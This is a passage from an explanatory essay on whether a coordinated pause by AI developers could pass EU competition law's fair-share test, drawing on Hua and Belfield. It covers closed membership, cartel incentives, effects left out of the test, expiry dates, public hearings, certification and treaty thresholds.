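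Closed membership is another warning sign. According to Hua and Belfield, if an audit gives companies a significant competitive advantage, every developer should be able to get one, and any admission rules should be objective and apply equally. A pause that only the four largest developers could join, followed by a label for "responsible" models that only they could use, would fail this requirement.

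Developers that just want a rest from competing are harder to detect. Suppose four companies each plan to spend €3 billion on a new model, mainly to avoid losing customers to each other. If they agree to cancel the models, they save €12 billion between them, even if the models would have been harmless. Their willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that the models are dangerous. They are like the soap makers who would all go clean under competition but would prefer to agree to stay dirty.

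Requiring developers to spend much of the savings on safety would make such an agreement less attractive. It would also fit Hua and Belfield's advice to move staff to safety research instead of sending them home. An authority would still have to check the work, because a developer could describe almost any work on reliability as safety research.

### What the test would miss

The test would exclude benefits to anyone who is not a customer. In the example above, a reduction of 0.3 points is worth €15 billion to everyone, while the delay costs users €10 billion. The pause would leave society €5 billion better off, but it fails the test because users receive only half the benefit, or €7.5 billion, which is less than the delay costs them. Without the pause, users would get better models sooner, but people who use no AI would lose the other €7.5 billion of protection.

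The test can also leave out people harmed by a pause. A delayed model might have helped scientists find a new drug. Patients who would have taken it lose from the pause, but their loss counts only if they are direct or indirect customers of the developers.

The fair-share test counts the losses of a start-up that builds its product on a large developer's model, because that start-up is a customer. A start-up that trains its own models is a competitor, so its losses count only if they eventually harm users. If it joins the pause, it may run out of money before the pause ends, while a larger rival can fund itself from existing sales. If it stays out, it may gain customers, but investors may hesitate to fund a company that the rest of the industry calls reckless.

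Such a company could complain to the Commission. Hua and Belfield think a rival that has fallen behind might do so to hold back the leaders. They add that it could have useful evidence if it took part in the early discussions. During an investigation, the Commission can order companies to suspend an agreement that risks serious and irreparable damage to competition. Each developer could still choose to wait, but could no longer rely on the others to do the same.

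The test also leaves out effects on workers. A pause might put builders of data centres out of work, while translators or programmers might keep their jobs for another six months. Neither effect would count, even if these workers used AI themselves, because the test covers only effects on people as users of AI.

### Expiry dates, hearings and certificates

An expiry date would reduce how much developers have to prove at once. A two-month pause would cost users about €3.3 billion instead of €10 billion, so it would have to reduce risk by about 0.13 points instead of 0.4. That is still impossible to measure, and two months may be too short to make anything safer. More importantly, the developers would have to return with new evidence. They might have found out why a model behaved dangerously, or repaired it and repeated the tests. If they had learned nothing, an authority would have a good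 reason to refuse an extension.

Ending a pause does not undo all its effects, because large developers can resume training but a small one that went bankrupt in the meantime cannot. This is less severe than the Irish beef plan, which was meant to remove competitors permanently, but it is a reason to let small companies describe their finances to the authority before the pause begins.

An Australian-style public hearing would give them that opportunity. It would also let people who use no AI object to a plan that gives their safety no weight. But the procedure takes about six months, which is far too long once a model has failed a safety test. An authority could instead hold the hearing in advance, on the threshold, the maximum length of a pause and the conditions for resuming. It would then only have to check whether a particular model had crossed the threshold. The public file could omit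 instructions for making weapons, though outsiders would then have to take some of the evidence on trust.

The EU has no such procedure, but in exceptional cases the Commission consults outsiders before it issues a guidance letter, and a pause that affected hundreds of millions of users could reasonably count as one.

Outside certification would help most with measurable facts. A public laboratory could certify how often a model succeeds in simulated attacks, that each developer has stopped training, and that a repaired model now passes. No laboratory could certify that a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.4 points rather than 0.3. Hua and Belfield want outside auditors to act independently of the companies that pay them.

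Governments could also agree on the threshold themselves. If a binding treaty set a precise capability limit and a signatory did not fully enforce it, developers might not need an exemption to agree to respect the limit, so nobody would have to calculate what share of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on their customers.
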